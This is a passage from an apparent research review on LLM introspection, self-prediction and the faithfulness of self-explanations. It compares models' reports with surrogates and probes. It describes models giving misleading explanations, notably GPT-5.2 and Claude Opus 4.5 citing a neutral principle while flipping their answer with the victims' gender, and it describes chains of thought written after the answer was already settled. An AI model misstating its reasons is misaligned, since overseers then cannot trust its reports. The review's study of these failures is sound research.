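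A rough formula converts such correlations into predictions of choices. Suppose that two sets of weights are centred on zero and have a correlation of r, and that the attributes vary independently. The two sets then favour the same option with a probability of about

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the correlations that Plunkett and colleagues report.

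| Source of the weights | Correlation with learned weights, GPT-4o | Same, GPT-4o-mini | Estimated agreement on choices, GPT-4o | Same, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's answers | 0.10 | −0.01 | 53% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 | 68% | 67% |
| Reports after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 | 77% | 77% |
| Weights the researchers intended | 0.84 | 0.87 | 82% | 84% |

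By this estimate, the trained reports would predict choices only five to seven points worse than the intended weights would. But the original models are a weak outside predictor, because they had no information about the agents. Someone who fitted a regression to the 50 training choices for each agent would recover the intended weights fairly accurately and probably predict choices at least as well as the trained reports. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but they make the similar point that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate its weights.

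Training in reporting also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had trained into them. Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 100 choices for each of 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from these choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is the study's most useful result for an analyst because the training contained no information about the new agents.

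It is weaker evidence of privileged access, though, because these choices depend on what the model thinks such a character would want, and another model may think much the same. Plunkett and colleagues compared the reports before and after training but did not compare them with an outside predictor's guesses. Part of the improvement could come from learning to express ordinary beliefs as numbers on the right scale.

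They also do not claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning may have given the models both their preferences and a tendency to describe them correctly. GPT-4o would then be recalling a fact about Macbeth's preferences rather than observing how it chooses for him. The recalled fact would predict those choices just as well, as long as it stayed up to date.

### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used a better-informed outside predictor, a second model trained on examples of the first model's behaviour. The task was to predict a property of the first model's answer without giving the answer. For example, the model might have to imagine completing "Near the summits of Mount" and name the second character of its completion. If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". Other questions asked whether its answer would be an odd or even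 number, or whether it would choose the option that seeks more wealth. The model had to reply without a chain of thought, and the researchers checked its prediction by giving it the original prompt in a separate conversation.

Untrained models did about as well as the majority baseline for each type of question. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. They trained the outsider on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

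| Target model | Accuracy in predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. A shortage of training examples doesn't seem to explain them either. When Binder and colleagues varied the amount of training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

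Two further experiments support the main result. In the first, the models answered with some randomness. If a model asked to continue a list of animals writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". The average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after it was trained on its own behaviour. Another model trained on Llama's behaviour was off by 21.3 points. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so neither model could have learned the probabilities directly from them.

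In the second, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On other prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A surrogate fitted to the old decisions would have kept predicting the old answers. Self-prediction therefore has an advantage for monitoring a system that its developer keeps updating, although 35.4% is too low to rely on.

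### How different the outsider is

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to this kind of test because models may predict each other badly simply because they differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. GPT-4o might complete the sentence about the mountain with "Everest", and examples of Llama's other answers may do little to shift its prediction to "Fuji". A near-copy of Llama would also answer "Fuji", and would predict Llama well without access to Llama's internal states. The gap between 48.5% and 31.8% may therefore measure how different the two models are.

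This fits Binder and colleagues' proposed explanation, self-simulation, in which the model works out what it would answer and then reads off the second character. In the online discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a reader objected that the answer and the prediction would then come from much the same process. One of the researchers agreed that this was quite possible but said the result was still not obvious, since models show no advantage in predicting themselves in many easily run experiments.

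Self-simulation would give Llama privileged access to what it would say, but only compared with an outsider who has nothing but examples of its behaviour. An analyst who can run Llama can give it the original prompt and read the answer, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is far more accurate. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same or less computation.

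Song and colleagues applied their standard to models' reports of their own temperature setting. They asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Each model also judged the others' sentences. Models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models' temperatures, and no better than chance.

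This test is weak evidence about whether a model can report how it makes decisions, however. The temperature setting takes effect only after the network has calculated the probabilities of the next fragment of text, so the network has no direct record of it. A model's priorities do affect its calculations, so it has at least something to report.

### A probe that sees only the input

Singh and colleagues used a much simpler outside predictor, a linear probe that uses only a model's *input embeddings*, the fixed lists of numbers that the model looks up for each fragment of text before any further processing. The probe therefore has information about which words are in the input, but none about what the model did with them. Probes of later activations test something different, because those activations reflect the model's processing.

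Their first target was an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues in which a model had to predict labels taken from its own internal activations. The inputs were short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. In one version, the researchers found the direction along which the model's activations for these descriptions varied most, and split the descriptions into two groups by their position along it. They then showed the model some of the descriptions with their group labels and asked it to label others. Success seemed to show that the model could monitor its own activations.

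Singh and colleagues repeated this with the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They trained the probes on 100 to 400 labelled descriptions, each represented by the average of its input embeddings, and compared the probes with a model that had seen the same number of examples. The probes predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The groups of descriptions evidently used different words, so a model could have learned to sort them without monitoring anything.

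In another version of the experiment, the labels came from a classifier that Ji-An and colleagues had trained to detect unethical actions from the activations. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical judgements before training the classifier, so its labels still depended on the activations but were no longer related to ethics. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the majority baseline, which suggests that they had earlier relied on recognising unethical actions. The drop doesn't show that a model is ignorant of its reasons, because an arbitrary pattern in its activations is unlikely to be a reason for anything it does.

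The second target was a study of conflicting beliefs by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. For example, a prompt might state that George Auriol worked in London, when the correct answer is Paris, and then ask where he worked. The researchers measured how strongly the true and false answers were present in the model's activations while it replied. To do this, they copied the activations into another prompt and checked whether the model then mentioned "Paris" or "London". They sorted the strength of each answer into three levels, gave the model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to predict the level.

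Singh and colleagues gave one probe only the embeddings of the subject and the false answer, here "George Auriol" and "London". They gave another only the true and false answers, "Paris" and "London". Neither input included the rest of the prompt or any other indication that it contained a false statement. The table shows accuracy on a test set in which the three levels were equally common, so guessing would score 33%.

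| What was predicted | Model itself | Probe given subject and false answer | Probe given true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of true answer | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, strength of false answer | 39% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of true answer | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of false answer | 41% | 50% | 48% |

The probes matched or beat the models in every row. Singh and colleagues suggest that the probes detected simple properties, such as how common a name is, because models' knowledge of famous subjects is more extensive and harder to change.

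But the probes learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. The comparison therefore shows that the words alone contain enough information to do as well as the models did, though not that an outsider could have found it with 30 examples. The comparison with Ji-An and colleagues' experiment is fairer in this respect because the probes and the models had equal numbers of examples.

When an input probe does as well as the model, the model's success is no longer evidence of privileged access. The model may still have such access, because two predictors can reach the same answer in different ways. The probe's success also doesn't make the model's report wrong. Suppose a model says it denied a loan because of the applicant's debts, and a probe that sees only the application predicts the same reason. That reason may be correct and may predict the next decision well, even though the analyst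 could have gotten it from the probe alone.

### Altered activations and suggestive prompts

If researchers alter a model's activations but leave its input unchanged, a predictor that sees only the input can't detect the change. In experiments by Jack Lindsey, Claude models sometimes detected when he had added a pattern representing a concept to their activations.

Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open-weight models and added a third condition, in which they put sentences in the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activations. Gemma 3 27B reported an altered state in 10.9% of the trials with altered activations, 48.5% of those with only the suggestive prompt, and none of those with neither. When they offered Llama 3.1 70B both explanations, it could not reliably tell them apart. With one wording of the question, when its activations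 had been altered, it correctly said so 40.2% of the time and blamed the prompt 37.6% of the time.

The models may therefore detect only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues argue that real introspection requires a model to represent its own state as a state, and not just react to it. They acknowledge that even a model that passed their three-way test might not do this. This requirement matters for theories of the mind but much less for prediction, because a signal that reliably indicates an unusual state is useful even if the model has no concept of its own states.

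### Training an outsider on the same data

Input probes show what an outsider can learn from words alone. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a whole language model as the outsider and applied Binder and colleagues' design to the causes of real behaviour.

An AI investigator first looked for odd replies to real users' prompts and tested possible explanations by editing the prompts. For example, the names used in a line of code caused Gemma 3 27B to explain it incorrectly. The line picked a random number that could be as high as 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies when the code named two quantities "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

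Each experiment yielded a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. The researchers left out experiments with results in between. The wrong guesses were plausible, because the investigator had considered them worth testing.

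Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access using Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on 23,944 questions about itself and separately trained the other model on the same data. They then tested both on new questions, 1,497 about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Neither model did better on questions about itself than the other model did.

All four trained models came close to Claude Opus 4.8 or matched it. Opus is a much stronger model, but it had not been trained on either target and saw only the conversation and the question. On similar questions about Gemma 3 27B, Opus was right 73% of the time when the edit mattered and 74% when it didn't.

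The researchers also tested whether models could tell if a cue in the prompt had changed their answer. In some prompts, users asked the model to judge someone's behaviour and added their own opinion. In others, a multiple-choice exam question came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. The model was shown its own reply and asked whether it would have answered differently without the cue. The true answer was yes in half of the cases, so guessing would score 50%. The accuracies in this table are calculated from the error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report.

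| Target model and cue | Model itself, untrained | Model itself, trained on other behaviours | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Without training, the models' reports carried almost no information about how the cues had affected their answers. In nearly every case, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the cue would change its answer. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B predicted no change in every case involving a user's opinion. Training on data that did not target planted cues still made the reports more accurate, but the untrained outside predictor was more accurate than the trained models in three of the four rows.

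On the exam questions, answers that a hint hadn't changed were more likely to be correct. This helped Opus, because a reader who knew the subject could often tell which hints had changed the model's answer. The exception, Qwen3-8B's 86.5%, isn't evidence of privileged access either, because Qwen had trained on examples of its own behaviour and Opus had seen none of them.

### Reconciling the results

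Earlier results on planted cues are mixed. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder's team found no self-advantage with GPT-4o and Llama 70B, but Belinda Li and colleagues found one with the same pair of 8-billion-parameter models used in the new test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the new result may conflict with Li's because the effect is fragile. Another possibility they raise is that when questions are very varied, both predictors may need all their training just to learn how the target usually behaves, and a self-advantage might appear only with more data.

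Karvonen and colleagues' result may also differ from Binder and colleagues' main result because the questions were harder to answer by self-simulation. A model can probably simulate a one-word completion while processing a question about it. To answer one of Karvonen and colleagues' questions by simulation, it would have to imagine an edited prompt, work out a long reply, and estimate how often that reply would contain a certain mistake. Binder and colleagues found that models struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Model size may also matter, since both models in the later test had only 8 billion parameters.

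If this is right, self-prediction has an advantage mainly where an analyst could most easily run the model and see what it does. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped readers predict its answers more than other models' explanations did.

### Accurate reports from the wrong source

A report can also be accurate for a reason that makes it unreliable later. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as a single neuron's activation at a particular word. The reports correlated strongly with the real activations on new text.

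The researchers then overwrote the neuron's activation with a random value. The reports still followed the random value for neurons in early layers and words close to the question, with correlations as high as 0.86, but they were no better than chance for late layers and earlier words. The models had apparently learned to guess the activation from other signals that normally accompany it instead of reading the neuron. Tang and colleagues call this *causal bypass*.

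Including overwritten values in the training largely solved the problem. The models also became better at reporting natural activations, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text such as Bengali. What they learned carried over to other word positions, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

The model reports in Plunkett and colleagues' study may have the same weakness. A model could have learned a description of Macbeth's tastes that is separate from whatever makes it choose low ceilings on his behalf. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the model on new choices in which Macbeth prefers high ceilings, without further training in reporting, and checking whether its reported weight also changes.

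## Self-explanations that improve prediction

A model that can't reliably say whether one cue changed its answer may still give explanations that help others predict its answers. Mayne and colleagues tested the few paragraphs of reasons that a model ordinarily gives with its answer. They had other language models read these explanations and predict how the target model would answer a similar case. For all 18 target models, the predictions were more accurate with the explanations than without them. This is the best evidence so far that stated reasoning contains information an analyst can use.

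### Predicting the answer to a similar case

The target models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and ranged from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model chose between two answers for cases from seven datasets. Three datasets concern heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer. Three others are about whether an employee will soon leave a company, whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and whether a bank's marketing persuaded someone to open a term deposit. The last consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed.

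Mayne and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset, 7,000 pairs in all. Outside the moral dilemmas, each case has 8 to 13 features, and the two cases in a pair differ in at most two of them. Both cases come from the dataset, which avoids the impossible patients that automatic editing can produce, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40.

The target model answered the first case, explained its answer in detail and listed the most important factors. A second model, the predictor, then guessed the target's answer to the second case, once given only the target's first answer and once given the explanation as well. The researchers averaged the results over five predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

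They measured the benefit as the *normalised simulatability gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

With the explanations, the predictors' accuracy on Qwen3-32B rose from 71.18% to 81.44%. The gain is 10.26 / 28.82, or 35.6%, which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed.

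| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest gain of the 18 models and Gemma 3 4B the highest. The smallest models' explanations were the least useful, but size made no consistent difference beyond a few billion parameters. Longer reasoning before the answer helped slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for GPT-5.2.

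The noise ceiling keeps the highest possible gain below 100%. Mayne and colleagues put this maximum at 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations produced 46% of the possible gain for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

The gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%. In an additional test with questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent, the gains were 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. A model's explanations may therefore help predict its medical decisions without helping to predict its moral ones.

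The target's stated confidence partly indicates which explanations to rely on. Explanations given with high confidence raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points, and those given with low confidence raised it by 4.5. The confident answers were no more likely to be correct than the less confident ones. This pattern was consistent for the commercial models but not for the small open ones.

### Weak and strong readers

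How much an explanation helped also depended on which predictor read it. In this table, a false alarm is a prediction that the target's answer would change when it stayed the same.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
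| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from the explanations, less than half as much as the others. Gemini 3 Flash without an explanation was more accurate than Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b with one, so switching from either model to Gemini improved accuracy more than adding an explanation did.

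Every predictor expected the target's answer to change too often, and much of the improvement came from the explanations reducing this bias. If the answer stayed the same in two thirds of the pairs, the drop in false alarms would have raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 12.3 points. Its whole gain was only 11.9 points, so it would have to have become slightly worse at spotting real changes. Under the same assumption, the drop in false alarms would account for 3.6 of Gemini 3 Flash's 4.8 points. Always predicting that the answer will stay the same would avoid every false alarm without any explanation, so it would be a useful extra baseline.

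Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour in free text and gave the explanations to reader models, which had to predict the effects of edits to the prompt. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### A model's own reasons and another model's

Any plausible explanation of why a patient seems ill might lead a reader who expects too many changes to expect fewer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The target model's own explanations were more useful in every family, with an advantage ranging from 1.7 points of normalised gain for Gemma to 4.3 for GPT-5.

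The target model's own explanations improved prediction reliably more than other models' explanations did, but only by about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from the target's own, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting.

When two models have different reasons, though, whether a prediction is correct can depend on which model's explanation the predictor sees. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered that a saleswoman would leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for two years at most, while Claude's emphasized that her pay and position were low for her age and degree. In the second case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now answered that she would stay, while Claude still answered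 that she would leave. All five predictors predicted both of these answers correctly when they saw the explanation from the model they were predicting, and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access, although they add in their online summary that models may simply have learned facts about themselves during training. The comparison with other models was also weak, because each of those models gave reasons for its own answer and none studied the target's past decisions to infer the target's reasons.

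### Explanations that mislead every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B.

The explanation doesn't always cause the error, since the predictors may have been wrong before they read it, or the target may have given an unusual answer by chance. The ceilings on the gain imply that even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would be wrong 6.4% of the time, which is close to the 7.4% of its explanations that misled every predictor. For Gemma 3 27B the figures are 2.6% and 6.2%, so chance can account for less than half of its misleading explanations.

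GPT-5.2 gave a seriously misleading explanation in one of the moral dilemmas. A car can continue ahead into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups are identical apart from gender, each with two doctors, an executive and one other person. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead, explaining that four people would die either way and that a car should generally keep to its course instead of swerving into pedestrians.

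The second case swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. The stated principle applies equally to this version, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal. In both cases, both models chose the option that killed the men, and neither mentioned gender.

The models answered each version only once, so this pair can't show whether they do it consistently. Fitting a surrogate to a few hundred such dilemmas, with gender as one of its cues, could show that.

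Hidden social bias does not seem to be the usual reason why explanations mislead. In the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead every predictor when the two people in a pair differed in race, sex or age than when they didn't. The features linked to misleading explanations were mostly ones an expert would expect to matter. In the breast cancer data, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead every predictor when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy.

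### Human readers

Explanations may help people less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The volunteers guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct guesses out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

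The volunteers' written comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. They were little use when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed, and sometimes a persuasive detail led a volunteer to abandon a correct guess. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

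Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models, which gained much more from the explanations, about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess. On one set of questions, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. An explanation that merely led it to guess would have raised its score. The models' guesses also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so gains measured with models are a poor guide to how much people would benefit.

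### Forms of explanation

Studies differ on which form of stated reasoning helps prediction most. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models wrote for the user helped predictors more than their raw chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth found the reverse when they asked three small models questions about Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5-mini predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

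They also tested explanations that the target model didn't write. A program altered parts of the passage, measured how much each change affected the target's answer, and named the most influential sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Type of explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
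|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, as measured by the program | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's explanation, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Like the surrogate, the measured sentence comes from observing how the target's output depends on its input. It helped three to five times as much as the explanations the models wrote after answering.

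The result for chains of thought is harder to interpret. In both of the examples that Hong and Roth print, the chain of thought discusses the follow-up question, although it was supposed to explain the answer to the first question. In one example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. This makes it easy to predict that the model will decline to answer. If such cases were common, they would explain much of the difference from Mayne and colleagues' finding. Llama's chains of thought also improved predictions of the other two models, by 18.2 points on average, so most of their value came from information about the passage and a smaller part was specific to Llama.

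Nobody can guess the exact wording of a longer text, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked whether GPT-4 Turbo's other answers contained the elements its explanations led people to expect. For news summaries, 81% to 89% of the expected elements appeared, but for medical advice only 51% to 59% did. The explanations of summaries stated general policies, such as including the key event, whereas those of medical advice depended on one patient's symptoms. The study had no condition without explanations, so it does not show how much they improved prediction.

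### One past answer or hundreds

These gains don't contradict the earlier results in favour of surrogates, because the explanations were compared with a much weaker baseline. That baseline was a predictor given one of the target's past answers, rather than a surrogate fitted to hundreds or thousands of them.

Mayne and colleagues report that Qwen3-0.6B almost always chose the same one of the two answers within a dataset. Even with its explanations, the predictors were right only 69.5% of the time. Anyone who had seen fifty of its answers would have noticed the habit and could probably have predicted the next one much better without reading the case.

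The six datasets of records would suit a surrogate well, since each case has only a few features, each with a few possible values. A surrogate would also cover cases unlike any that the target has explained. In a test with pairs of cases that differed in up to five features, explanations became less useful as the cases differed in more features. But an explanation is available after a single decision, before there is enough data to fit a surrogate.

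### An experiment with four arms

A direct comparison would have the same reader predict the same held-out decisions under four conditions. In each condition, the reader would see the new case and the target model's answer to a similar case.

| Arm | Surrogate's prediction | Target's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no |
| Surrogate only | yes | no |
| Explanation only | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes |

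Suppose accuracy were 71% with neither aid, 88% with the surrogate alone, 81% with the explanation alone and 90% with both. The explanation would add 10 points for someone with nothing else, but only 2 for someone who already had the surrogate. An accuracy of 88% with both would mean the explanation added nothing to the surrogate, and a lower accuracy would mean it had led readers to abandon correct predictions, as happened with some of Hong and Roth's volunteers.

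The result could depend on the details of the experiment. The reader should be strong, since a weak reader makes explanations look more useful than they are. The researchers should also vary the number of decisions used to fit the surrogate, to find when explanations stop helping. Another model's explanations would serve as a control. In the last arm, a reader might combine the two sources badly, so the researchers should also use a small regression to combine the surrogate's prediction with the one based on the explanation.

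Such an experiment wouldn't need new data, because Mayne and colleagues have released their cases. 7,000 pairs are enough to detect small effects. If two arms gave different predictions for 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.4 percentage points.

None of the studies discussed so far includes all four arms. The closest is *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), which asked two small models yes-or-no questions on topics such as hiring, moral dilemmas and harmful requests. Its surrogate was a logistic regression on numerical representations of each question's text. The study compared this surrogate with GPT-4, which received the target's answers to the ten most similar past questions, either alone or with the target's explanations of those answers. The scores measure how far the predicted probabilities of "yes" were from the target's real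 ones, with 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Predictor | Flan-Alpaca 3B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with ten past answers | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with ten past answers and explanations | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Once GPT-4 had ten past answers, the explanations did not improve its predictions, although it could use an accurate explanation when given one. Mills and colleagues tested this by replacing the target with an artificial one that followed a simple weighted formula. GPT-4 scored 0.54 (lower is better) from past answers alone and 0.16 when it also had the formula's true weights, while the regression scored 0.35. An accurate and complete explanation can therefore help GPT-4 predict better than a fitted surrogate, but the real models' explanations were evidently far from accurate and complete.

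These results may not apply to current models. Both target models were weak even for 2023, and Mayne and colleagues found that very small models give the least useful explanations. The comparison also put the surrogate at a disadvantage, because Mills and colleagues deliberately selected questions that a logistic regression predicted badly. They didn't test explanations without past answers, or the regression combined with explanations.

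Two other experiments trained a second model to copy the target, with and without explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one such test, using explanations that identify important parts of the input. Hong and Roth trained small models on a target's answers, either alone or with its explanations, and only chains of thought consistently made the copies more accurate. For an analyst who has many of the target's past decisions, this comparison matters most. However, the copies were language models themselves, so it is unclear whether explanations would also improve on a readable surrogate's predictions.

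## Probes that predict the answer before the reasoning is written

A chain of thought can help a reader predict a model's answer either because the model worked out the answer as it wrote, or because it settled on the answer beforehand and wrote text that leads up to it. To find out which, researchers train a linear probe to predict the answer from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The model computes activations for every fragment of text, and they reflect its own processing, unlike the input embeddings in the self-knowledge tests.

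If the probe succeeds, the answer was probably largely settled by then, and the reasoning that follows may not have produced it. The reasoning could still be accurate. A model that has already decided to deny a loan because of the applicant's debts may then write that the debts are too high, but it could also write something else and still deny the loan.

### A probe made from two averages

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built such probes for five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Every prompt asked a yes-or-no question and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon and proceeded as follows:

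1. Let the model reason and answer 500 training questions, and sort the questions by its answer.
2. Average the activations for the "yes" questions, and separately for the "no" questions.
3. Subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result is the probe's direction.
4. Score each new question by how closely its activations point in that direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same).

In an invented example with two activations per question instead of thousands, the "yes" average is (3, 1) and the "no" average is (1, 2), so the direction from "no" to "yes" is (2, −1). A new question with activations (4, 1) scores 0.76 and one with (1, 3) scores −0.14, so the probe rates "yes" as more likely for the first question than for the second.

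The usual measure of such a probe is *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC differs from fidelity, which is the share of predictions that are correct. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a fidelity of about 64%, 0.90 to 82% and 0.99 to 95%.

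### Answers that were readable in advance

Cox and colleagues tested the models on four tasks: judging whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible. For 50 correct answers per model and task, they also replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or an altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

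| Task | Probe's AUROC | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On most tasks, the probes predicted the models' answers very well, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach those answers. But misleading reasoning often changed the answers, so they were not fixed before the reasoning began. The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, raising the largest Gemma model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

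However, a weak probe doesn't prove that a model needed its reasoning. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logical deduction, the probe's AUROC was only 0.69, yet removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers. The model could evidently still work out the answers after the colon, which was beyond the last position the probe covered.

### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether the probe's direction influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called *steering*. In the invented example, adding twice the direction to (1, 3) gives (5, 1), which raises the score from −0.14 to 0.79.

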